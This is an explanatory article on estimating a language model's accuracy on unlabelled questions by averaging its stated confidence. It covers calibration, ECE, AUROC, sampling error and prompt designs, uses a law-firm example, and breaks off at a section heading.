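# Forecasting a language model's accuracy on a task by averaging its stated confidence

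## Stated confidence and the problem of forecasting accuracy without labels

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. A user can ask a model how likely its answer to a question is to be right, and it will write something like "85%". Researchers call this number verbalized or stated confidence. Its average over a set of questions can serve as a forecast of the model's accuracy. If the average is 85%, one might expect about 85% of the answers to be right.

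The forecast would be most useful to someone who has no answer key. Suppose a law firm has 400 questions about its own contracts and wants to know, before it relies on a model, what share of them the model will get right. Nobody has written down the correct answers, and having lawyers do so would take up the time the firm hoped to save. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) states this problem formally. The inputs are a model, a prompt and a set of unanswered questions (plus, in the paper's version, graded results from other tasks). The output is an estimate of the model's accuracy, and its error is the absolute difference between that estimate and the accuracy that a full answer key would give.

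They also compared every estimate with the simple alternative of labeling a few questions. The firm could have a lawyer answer 40 of the 400 questions, picked at random, and grade the model on those. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of that small test is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. A forecast without labels has to be about that accurate to be a useful substitute, unless even 40 answers cost too much.

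### Why a benchmark score may not carry over

The firm could also look up the model's score on a published test of legal questions. But the questions a model is given in use differ systematically from those in the test, a problem called distribution shift.

One such difference is that published questions are old. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem in a published test into a template with replaceable quantities and a program that computes the answer, so that they could generate fresh versions. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.46% to 70.25% on the fresh versions, and every model did worse. The drop was 7 points for the 2025 problems, which had circulated for less time. Accuracy barely changed on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but much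 less widely used, or on GSM8K, which is easy and very widely used. This pattern suggests that the models were familiar with particular hard problems. The AIME results rest on only 30 problems a year, but the 2024 drop was still about twice the 2025 drop when two other models wrote the variants. A firm's private questions are like the fresh versions, because models are unlikely to have seen them before.

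The reason a score drops is often unclear. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of those posted in 2020 or earlier, 43.1% of those from 2021 to 2024 and 47.2% of those from 2025 (only 36 puzzles). The newer puzzles may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the training data. For nine models tested on puzzles up to 2026, *Puzzling-Bench* could not separate the two explanations. A forecaster doesn't need to know which is right, because the score on older puzzles is too high an estimate for the newer ones either way.

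Wording also affects accuracy. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on rephrased problems from three benchmarks. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one phrasing was 74.7 points higher than the share it solved under every phrasing. This is a harsh comparison, because the second share can only shrink as phrasings are added, and no single rewording would move a score that far. Still, a published score comes from one phrasing, and the firm's lawyers will use others. Performance also depends on who writes the prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), models that had learned from one user group's prompts were tested on a second group's prompts, and they lost 88% of head-to-head comparisons to models that had learned from that second group.

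*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging result for estimating a model's performance on one task from its score on another. Models predicted one column of a table from the others, across 31 tables of data such as surveys, medical records and flight delays. Varying the target column gave 316 tasks. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance; the rest was between tasks on the same table. The share between tables rose to 53% when performance was measured relative to a conventional model trained on labelled data, so part of the variation within tables reflects how predictable each column is for any model. The models were small ones from 2024, and predicting a person's income bracket isn't much like reading a contract. But the user wants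 the absolute figure, and by that measure success at one task was little help in predicting success at another on the same data.

### Three sources of a per-question confidence

Without labels, the remaining evidence comes from the model's own behaviour on the new questions. There are three main kinds, and a single arithmetic question can illustrate them all. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses the example "What is 952 − 55?", which the model correctly answers with 897. The stated confidence of 61% below is from that paper, and the other figures below are invented.

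*Stated confidence.* After "897" the model writes "Confidence: 61%". The confidence is 0.61.

*Token-probability confidence.* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the question is multiple choice, with 897 as option A, and the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.15, "C" 0.03 and "D" 0.02, with the rest going to tokens that are not options. Fu and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all options, which here gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. For a free-form answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but Lin and her co-authors point out that the result measures uncertainty about a string of text. For example, "897" and "the answer is 897" make the same claim but split the probability between them. One way to avoid this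 is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

Sampling agreement measures confidence by how often a model repeats an answer. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model is asked a question ten times and answers 897 seven times, 907 twice and 997 once, its confidence in 897 is 0.7. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) uses ten samples and notes that confidence can then change only in steps of 0.1. Longer answers need a rule for deciding whether two of them agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses numeric matching for mathematics and, for other questions, checks that each answer implies the other. Agreement measures repeatability, so a model that makes the same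 mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 1.

The three differ in price and in what the user must be able to see:

| Source | What the user must see | Calls per question | Calls for 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1 or 2 | 400 or 800 |
| Token probability of the chosen option | Token probabilities | 1 | 400 |
| Sampling agreement, ten samples | Text only | 10 | 4,000 |

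Getting an answer and a stated confidence takes one call if the model gives them together and two if the user asks for the confidence afterwards. *PIE* (2025) distinguishes these two methods. Asking for the confidence several times and averaging the results, as in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), takes more calls. Asking the model whether its answer is "True" also adds a second call.

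Only token probabilities require access to more than the model's text. The user doesn't need the model's weights, but the provider must return the probabilities along with the text, and many providers of proprietary models don't. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page says that support for such options varies by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's user forum, one contributor quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). With such a model, the user can either use stated confidence or pay for repeated answers.

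### Calibration, ECE and AUROC on ten questions

A confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, whatever its source. The table below gives ten invented questions, with a model's stated confidence in each answer and the grade an answer key would give it.

| Question | Stated confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right |
| 4 | 90% | right |
| 5 | 80% | right |
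| 6 | 80% | right |
| 7 | 80% | wrong |
| 8 | 80% | wrong |
| 9 | 60% | right |
| 10 | 60% | wrong |

The average stated confidence is 80% and the accuracy is 70%. Used as a forecast, the average is 10 points too high.

A model is calibrated if Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every confidence level p it uses. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The model in the table isn't calibrated, because it gets all four of its 90% answers right, two of its four 80% answers, and one of its two 60% answers.

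Expected calibration error (ECE) turns those mismatches into one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the questions:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The differences here are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so ECE = 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.18, or 18 points. This is larger than the 10-point error of the average because the model was underconfident at 90% and overconfident elsewhere, and these errors partly cancel in the average but not in ECE. Real tests use many more questions and usually a fixed set of bins; *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) uses ten.

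AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Four of the right answers have 90% confidence, two have 80% and one has 60%. Each of the two wrong answers at 80% has lower confidence than four right answers and ties with two, which adds 5 to the score. The wrong answer at 60% has lower confidence than six right answers and ties with one, which adds 6.5. The total is 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5 / 21, or about 0.79. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

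Suppose the model had written 70% next to all ten answers. The average would match the accuracy exactly and ECE would be zero, but AUROC would drop to 0.5 because every pair is a tie. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) makes this objection to ECE with a model that is right half the time and always assigns 0.5 confidence. Such a model is ideal for the law firm's forecast, though useless for deciding which answers to distrust. Conversely, halving every number in the table would leave AUROC at 0.79, because the order wouldn't change, but would lower the forecast to 40%. The firm therefore can't use a high AUROC to judge whether the average will be near the true accuracy.

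### From GPT-3's arithmetic to asking a chat model

Research on stated confidence goes back mainly to a 2022 study by Lin and colleagues, who credit Gwern Branwen with a demonstration on trivia questions two years earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, by continuing its training on their own examples. Each example contained an arithmetic question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence, which they set to the percentage of questions of that type that GPT-3 answered correctly. In one example, GPT-3 correctly subtracts 7 from 58, and the confidence is 44% because that was its success rate on questions of that type. GPT-3 therefore learned to write accuracy rates for types of question, which is very close to what the law firm wants.

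They then moved the model from addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%, to questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, where it was 65%. They scored each confidence by its squared distance from 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), on a scale where lower is better. Stated confidence scored 22.0, the token probabilities of the answers 37.4, and a constant guess carried over from the training questions 34.1. The model's stated confidence rose on the easier questions, but not enough, so it remained underconfident. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, scoring 10.4 against 15.5 for stated confidence and 15.3 for the constant. Stated confidence therefore had moderate success under a fairly narrow shift, from one sort of arithmetic to another.

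Later researchers mostly dropped the fine-tuning and asked the model to state its confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* credits Lin and colleagues for its plain prompt, "Read the question, provide your answer, and report your confidence in this answer", although their GPT-3 had needed either fine-tuning or dozens of worked examples in the prompt. According to Cook and Song, one motive for asking was the finding that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can damage the calibration of its token probabilities.

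Most of the work since then has been about deciding which single answers to trust and which to send to a human. Fu and colleagues made this point in 2023, when they included the average confidence over a whole set as one of their baselines. They averaged token probabilities, and could compute this baseline only for multiple-choice questions, because their confidence score for free-form answers didn't run from 0 to 1 as accuracy does. A stated percentage is already on the same scale as accuracy. Ren and colleagues averaged stated confidences over whole tasks. Across their 31 main tasks, the average correlated strongly with performance for GPT-4o, but much less for three weaker models. They measured performance by the AUROC of the predictions themselves, so even the GPT-4o result shows that the average helped to rank tasks, but not whether an average of 80% means that 80% of the answers are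 right.

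## When the average of stated confidences equals accuracy

Suppose a model answers n questions. Let cᵢ be its stated confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be the grade an answer key would give, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The forecast is the mean of the confidences, the accuracy is the mean of the grades, and the signed gap is the difference:

average stated confidence = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

accuracy = (1/n) Σ yᵢ

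signed gap = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means the model is overconfident on the set as a whole. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They borrow it from psychology and call it overconfidence.

Researchers have long applied this estimator to other classifiers, using the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class as the confidence. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, point out that papers proposing more elaborate methods usually include it as a baseline without explaining why it should work. They prove that it works if the model is calibrated.

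### Why calibration is enough

Group the answers by confidence level. The overall accuracy is the accuracy at each level, weighted by how often the model uses that level. If the model is calibrated, its accuracy at level p is p, so

Pr(correct) = Σ Pr(confidence = p) × Pr(correct | confidence = p) = Σ Pr(confidence = p) × p

where the sums run over all levels p. The last expression is the average confidence. Only the second equals sign needs calibration, since the first holds for any model.

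No real model is perfectly calibrated, so it's more useful to know how wrong the forecast can be when calibration is imperfect. *Beyond ECE* (2026) rewrites expected calibration error in a form that makes the answer easy to see:

ECE = (1/n) Σ over bins | Σ over answers in the bin (yᵢ − cᵢ) |

Without the absolute value bars, this would be the signed gap with its sign reversed. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), so

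|signed gap| ≤ ECE

If a model has an ECE of 3 points on a set of questions, its average confidence is within 3 points of its accuracy on that set.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove essentially the same bound in a different way in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers and underconfidence as the average shortfall from 100% on right answers. They then weight overconfidence by the share of answers that are wrong and underconfidence by the share that are right, and show that the difference can't exceed the calibration error. That weighted difference is the signed gap. In the ten-question table above, the three wrong answers have an average confidence of 73.3%, which contributes 0.3 × 73.3 = 22 points. The seven right answers fall short of 100% by an average of 17.1 points, which contributes 0.7 × 17.1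 = 12 points. The difference is the 10-point gap.

For any choice of bins, ECE is at least as large as the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. With a single bin, the two are equal, and splitting a bin can only raise ECE or leave it unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binned ECE never exceeds the ECE computed at each exact confidence level, and shows that it can be far smaller. In its example, the exact ECE is 0.5, but the ECE with two bins is close to zero. A low binned ECE is therefore a poor reason to trust the confidence stated for a single answer, but it still limits the forecast's error.

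### Errors that cancel

Calibration isn't necessary for a good forecast, though. Suppose three invented models each give 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, so that all three have an average stated confidence of 75%.

| Model | Right answers at 90% | Right answers at 60% | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Errors cancel | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75% | 0 | 10 points |
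| Errors add up | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65% | +10 points | 10 points |

The two miscalibrated models have the same ECE, but one model's average confidence equals its accuracy and the other's is 10 points too high. ECE ignores the direction of each error, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes. If a paper reports only ECE, the forecast's error could therefore be anything from zero up to the ECE.

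Real models come close to both cases. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess was within some number of years of the truth. They scored the guesses with actuarial life tables. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1% and a score of 54.2%, a gap of 0.1 points, but its ECE was 2.9 points. For Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, the gap and the ECE were both about 27 points, as one would expect if nearly all the errors were in the same direction.

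A forecast that relies on errors cancelling can fail when the mix of questions changes. Suppose the "errors cancel" model answers 100 new questions, stating 90% confidence on 80 of them and 60% on the other 20. It is still right on 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, so its average confidence is 84% but its accuracy is 78%. The calibrated model would also forecast 84%, and would be right. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe this problem in image classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. Such classifiers are often overconfident about the common classes and underconfident about the rare ones. Adjusting all the confidences in the same way until their average matches the accuracy can widen the differences between classes, and the estimate is then less accurate on new data.

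### Calibration on one set of questions doesn't guarantee it on another

The proof applies only if the model is calibrated on the firm's questions, which the firm can't check without labels. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) notes that average confidence is well known to approximate accuracy for a calibrated model, but that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, especially when the test data differ from the training data. That is also when someone is most likely to want an estimate. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for radar in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. When the background echoes change, a detector tends to give high confidence to wrong classes, so the average is usually too high.

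In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) calibrated classifiers on labelled data like their training data, then compared each classifier's average confidence with its accuracy on different data. The mean absolute error was 2.4 percentage points for a text classifier on Amazon reviews and 6.0 points for an image classifier on naturally collected variants of its test set. It was 26.1 points in one of the hardest cases, where the new images showed subtypes of each class that were absent from training. These classifiers have built-in probabilities, so the results are weak evidence about the confidence a chat model will state. Kivimäki and colleagues add that the usual claim that calibration worsens on shifted data is based on one family of classifiers and one calibration method.

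Garg and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of the original data, including its labels, and of the new questions isn't enough to determine accuracy on the new questions. One also needs an assumption strong enough to fix how the right answers depend on the questions. For example, suppose two law firms in different countries send a model the same 400 questions with the same contracts attached, and neither mentions which country's law applies. The right answer differs between the countries for 60 of the questions. Because the inputs are identical, any forecast based on the model's confidences is the same for both firms, but its accuracy can differ between them by up to 15 points.

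So averaging confidences always requires assuming that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is either close to zero on the new questions or close to a value known from elsewhere. Whether either assumption holds for language models has to be tested.

### Discrimination is a separate property

Halving every confidence in the ten-question table, or shifting them all by the same amount, leaves AUROC at 0.79. Lowering each by 10 points brings the average down to 70%, the same as the accuracy. If the model then states each confidence 15 points higher, the average becomes 85%, 15 points above the accuracy, and AUROC is still 0.79.

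The constant 70% in the earlier example had the opposite combination, a perfect forecast with an AUROC of 0.5. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes such a constant as a way to "cheat" on calibration. The firm can tolerate this as long as accuracy stays the same. But if accuracy is 50% on the next set of questions and the model still states 70% for every answer, the forecast will be 20 points too high.

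This is why papers on confidence often report both kinds of measure, as *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) does. Kivimäki and colleagues also warn against confusing the accuracy of a model with the accuracy of a filter built on its confidences. If the firm accepts answers above some confidence and sends the rest to a lawyer, how often this filter sorts answers correctly depends on the threshold. The forecast of the model's accuracy is the average confidence over all the answers, accepted or not.

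### Bias and sampling error

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, 30 at 90% and 10 at 80%. Its average stated confidence is (60 × 95 + 30 × 90 + 10 × 80) / 100 = 92%. If 78 of the answers match the answer key, accuracy is 14 points below that average. In principle, bad luck alone could explain the gap.

To check, assume that the model is calibrated. Each answer is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "right" with probability cᵢ. If the tosses are independent, the number of right answers follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution whose coins may have different biases. Its mean is Σ cᵢ = 92. Its variance is

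Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) = 60 × 0.0475 + 30 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.16 = 7.15

and the standard deviation is √7.15, or about 2.7 answers. A calibrated model would therefore get between about 87 and 97 right in 95% of such sets. The actual figure of 78 is more than five standard deviations below the mean, so luck is not a serious explanation.

Collecting more questions doesn't help with this. Suppose the firm adds unlabelled questions of the same kind, the model uses the three confidence levels in the same proportions, and it continues to get 78% right:

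| Questions | Average stated confidence | 95% interval for accuracy, if calibrated | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 87% to 97% | 14 points |
| 400 | 92% | 89% to 95% | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 92% | 91.5% to 92.5% | 14 points |

If a model's stated confidences are biased, averaging more of them narrows the interval around the wrong number, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but not bias. A user may well be more misled by "92%, plus or minus half a point" than by "92%, plus or minus five points".

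If the firm wants to know the model's accuracy on all the questions its lawyers might ask, not just those it has collected, it faces a second source of sampling error, because a different batch would have a slightly different average confidence. In the example the confidences have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 4.6 / √100, or about half a point. Kivimäki and colleagues show that for n questions the standard error is at most 1/(2√n), whatever the spread of confidences. That is 5 points for 100 questions and 2.5 for 400. With enough questions, a calibrated model's average confidence therefore gets as close to its true accuracy as one likes.

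The intervals were tested on simulated data. Confidences were drawn from a fixed distribution, and each answer was marked right with probability equal to its confidence. In 10,000 trials at each of several batch sizes, from 100 to 500 answers, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The average confidence also stayed close to the accuracy when the data changed from 89.7% right answers to 83.8%. Because the simulation guaranteed calibration, these results confirm that the formula works for a calibrated model but don't show whether any particular model is calibrated.

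The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the firm's 400 questions concern 20 contracts and the model misreads one contract, it may get 20 answers wrong. The real interval would then be wider than the calculated one, even for a calibrated model.

### What a forecast is worth in marked answers

Whether a gap is large depends on what else the firm could do. It can still mark a random sample of n answers, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) at a true accuracy of p. Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79% across their models and question sets, a gap of 9 points. Setting the standard error equal to 9 points gives

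n = 0.79 × 0.21 / 0.09² ≈ 20

So a forecast that is off by 9 points at 79% accuracy is about as good as marking 20 randomly chosen answers. The same calculation for other errors, also at 79% accuracy, gives:

| Error of the forecast | Marked answers with the same standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 184 |
| 5 points | 66 |
| 9 points | 20 |
| 14 points | 8 |

The number of answers rises with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error makes a forecast worth four times as many.

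I would read these equivalents as generous to the forecast.

The 9 points are an average of signed gaps. Overconfidence on some question sets partly offsets underconfidence on others, so the typical error on a single set is at least 9 points. A sample's standard error is also a little larger than its average absolute error. Measured by average absolute error, about 13 marked answers would match a 9-point miss. The firm can estimate a marked sample's uncertainty from the sample itself, but it doesn't know how large the forecast's bias is.

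Fu and colleagues trained a small additional model to predict accuracy from the whole distribution of token-probability confidences, using graded results from other tasks. On average, its estimates were as accurate as those from marking 40 answers per task, and in 2 of the 12 settings they were as accurate as those from marking 128. The language models tested dated from 2022 and 2023, and the method requires a collection of graded tasks that many users won't have.

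### Level, order and change

So far the aim has been to get the right number for one task. A user might instead want to know which of several tasks a model does best, or whether its accuracy has dropped since last month. These aims need different properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose that accuracy is 80%, 65% and 50% on three tasks, and that three invented models with these accuracies have the following average stated confidences:

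| Model | Task at 80% | Task at 65% | Task at 50% | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Difficulty slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 1 | 1 |
| B | 67% | 65% | 63% | 8.7 points | 1 | 0.13 |
| C | 70% | 72% | 55% | 7.3 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The absolute error, which is the size of the signed gap, measures how closely a model's average stated confidence matches its accuracy on one task. Model C has the lowest absolute error on average, although none of the three models does very well.

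Rank correlation measures how well the average confidences order several tasks by accuracy. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The averages for Models A and B both give the right order. A constant bias doesn't change the order, and neither does a narrow range of averages, provided that the differences are larger than the sampling error. Model C has the smallest mean absolute error, but its averages put the 65% task above the 80% one.

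Detecting a drop in accuracy depends on the difficulty slope, which is how many points average confidence changes when accuracy changes by one point. If the gap between average confidence and accuracy stays constant, the two change by the same amount. Model A's average confidence is always 15 points too high, but it still falls by 10 points when accuracy does. Model B's average confidence falls by only 1.3 points for the same drop in accuracy.

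A fall in accuracy can still be detected when the slope is small. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to flag measurements that are too far from their usual value, typically by three standard errors, and Kivimäki and colleagues discuss using them to monitor deployed models. Suppose the firm sends 400 questions a month and the confidences have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, as in the earlier example. Three standard errors are then about 0.7 points. Accuracy would have to fall by about 0.7 points to trigger an alarm with a slope of 1, and by about 5 points with Model B's slope. Even after a 5-point fall, Model B's average confidence would have dropped by less than a point, so the firm could easily underestimate the problem. The firm would also get an alarm if something else, such as a new prompt, lowered the stated confidences enough without affecting accuracy.

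A plot of average confidence against accuracy, with one point per task, shows all three measures. Garg and colleagues judge estimators by how close the points lie to the line y = x. This is the most demanding standard because it requires both the right level and a slope of 1. Michael and colleagues regress overconfidence on difficulty. If accuracy falls by one point for each point of difficulty, their coefficient is 1 minus the difficulty slope. A coefficient of 0 then means that overconfidence is the same on easy and hard questions, and a coefficient of 1 means that stated confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

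## How the confidence question is put to the model

The gap between average stated confidence and accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model. If the law firm rewords its request, the model may state different confidences, and it may also give different answers. These are the main designs, with typical wording:

| Design | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | "Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct." |
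| Confidence in a second turn | (after the answer) "How likely is it that your guess is correct?" |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses and a probability for each." |
| Every option | "Give a probability for each of A, B, C and D. They must add up to 100%." |
| Reasoning first | "Work through the problem step by step, then give your answer and your confidence in it." |
| Confidence before any attempt | "Don't answer yet. How likely are you to get this question right?" |
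| Classes in words | "Describe your confidence as one of: almost certain, highly likely, likely, about even..." |
| Repeated asking | Any of the above, several times per question |

### One answer and one number

The plainest design asks for an answer and a confidence in the same reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared it with several alternatives on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which play on common misconceptions. This is GPT-3.5's ECE in percentage points:

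| How GPT-3.5 gave its confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, same reply | 6.8 | 23.4 | 38.9 |
| One guess, second turn | 13.1 | 34.0 | 43.1 |
| Reasoning and one guess, then second turn | 11.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Four guesses, same reply | 5.4 | 6.5 | 20.3 |
| Four guesses, second turn | 5.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 |
| Words, converted to numbers | 6.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 14.0 | 25.6 | 45.1 |

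The signed gap can't exceed ECE, so each figure is also a ceiling on the error of the average. (The paper's definition of ECE has the word "squared" in brackets. If the errors really were squared, the ceilings would be the square roots of these figures.)

When the model gave one guess and its confidence in the same reply, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement on all three datasets, though only slightly lower on SciQ. The same was true of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Results for the Claude models were mixed. Stated confidence did worse on SciQ for both, and on TruthfulQA for Claude 1. Later evidence is less favourable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four sets of factual questions and found an average ECE of 38.4 points for stated confidence and 28.0 for token probabilities. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, because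 Tian and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from ten samples, and several of the nine newer models were small. For GPT-4o, the two methods were about equal.

Asking for the confidence in a second turn made GPT-3.5's single guesses worse calibrated on every dataset. Since the model was mostly overconfident, the second turn probably raised its average confidence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, instead asked for the confidence in a fresh conversation that showed the model the question and its answer, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Of their five prompts, this one gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over the plain prompt.

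Their study, the other founding comparison, had much worse results. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets of arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic, legal and ethical questions. With the plain prompt, average ECE ranged from 18.0 points for GPT-4 to 52.0 for GPT-3. Average AUROC was 0.63 for GPT-4 and below 0.57 for the rest, so the stated confidences were also little help in finding wrong answers.

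The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Tian and colleagues tested recall of facts and warned that their results might not hold for reasoning. With the plain prompt in the other study, models answered word problems without working through them, got many wrong, and still stated confidences between 80% and 100%. A forecast from this prompt would have been accurate only for tasks that were easy for the model.

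### Several guesses

A model usually gives its top guess a lower probability when it also has to name alternatives. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident if they first consider how they might be wrong. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer, and its probability as the confidence. On SciQ, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one cut its expected calibration error from 23.4 to 6.5 points. GPT-4's error fell from 20.1 to 5.6.

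The four-guess prompt didn't help when there was little overconfidence to remove. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.4 to 4.1 points, and Claude 1's rose from 4.9 to 7.5. A prompt that lowers confidence on every task will make the forecast too low on some of them, and without labels the firm can't tell which.

If the question is multiple choice, the user can instead ask for a probability for every option and divide each by the total. Suppose a model writes 80% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. These add up to 140%, so the normalised confidence in A is 80/140, or 57%. If it writes 60%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the total is 80% and the confidence in A rises to 75%. Normalising can therefore move the average in either direction. With four options, the normalised confidence in the top answer is always at least 25%, so the forecast will be too high on trick questions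 where the model does worse than chance. Neither of the 2023 studies included this design in its comparison.

### Reasoning before the answer

Xiong and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced ECE on some tasks and hardly at all on others. These are their results for GPT-3.5, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Step by step | Several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
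| Date Understanding | 47.0 | 23.4 | 26.1 |
| Professional Law | 44.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 26.0 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| Business Ethics | 23.4 | 30.0 | 12.4 |
| Mean | 41.3 | 25.0 | 17.8 |

Reasoning improved the forecast mainly because the model got more answers right, while its stated confidences stayed between 80% and 100%. With this prompt, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence on every one. The forecast was only 6.4 points too high, but it would have been 100% whatever the accuracy.

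This also explains why Tian and colleagues found almost no benefit from reasoning. Working step by step doesn't help much if the model either knows a fact or doesn't. In the Professional Law row, which is relevant to the law firm, asking for several guesses improved calibration far more than reasoning did.

Many current models reason by default before they answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen 3 30B, one that reasons first and one that answers directly. On hard tasks, confidence (rescaled as explained below) exceeded accuracy by 34 points for the reasoning version and by 57 points for the other. The two versions also differ in training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference, and 34 points is still a very large error.

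One variant asks the model for its confidence in each step of its answer and multiplies these to get a confidence in the whole answer. Five steps at 95% give 77% and ten give 60%, so the average depends heavily on how many steps the model divides its work into. Multiplying also assumes that each confidence is the probability that the step is right given that the earlier steps are right, but the stated confidences may not be conditional in this way.

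### Confidence before any attempt

A user can also ask for confidence before the model answers, either for one question or for a whole set at once. Only this design could produce a forecast before the firm pays for any answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate their confidence, expected effort or ability before deciding whether to answer a hard question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32.2% without a prior rating, 35.2% after rating its confidence and 39.4% after rating its expected effort. The ratings therefore carried some information about the answers to come. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain was less than a percentage point.

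These results concern the choice of which questions to answer, so they don't show whether ratings given before an attempt average higher or lower than ratings given after one. The distinction between the two may also be less clear with a reasoning model, because it can work out the answer before it writes the rating.

### Words instead of numbers

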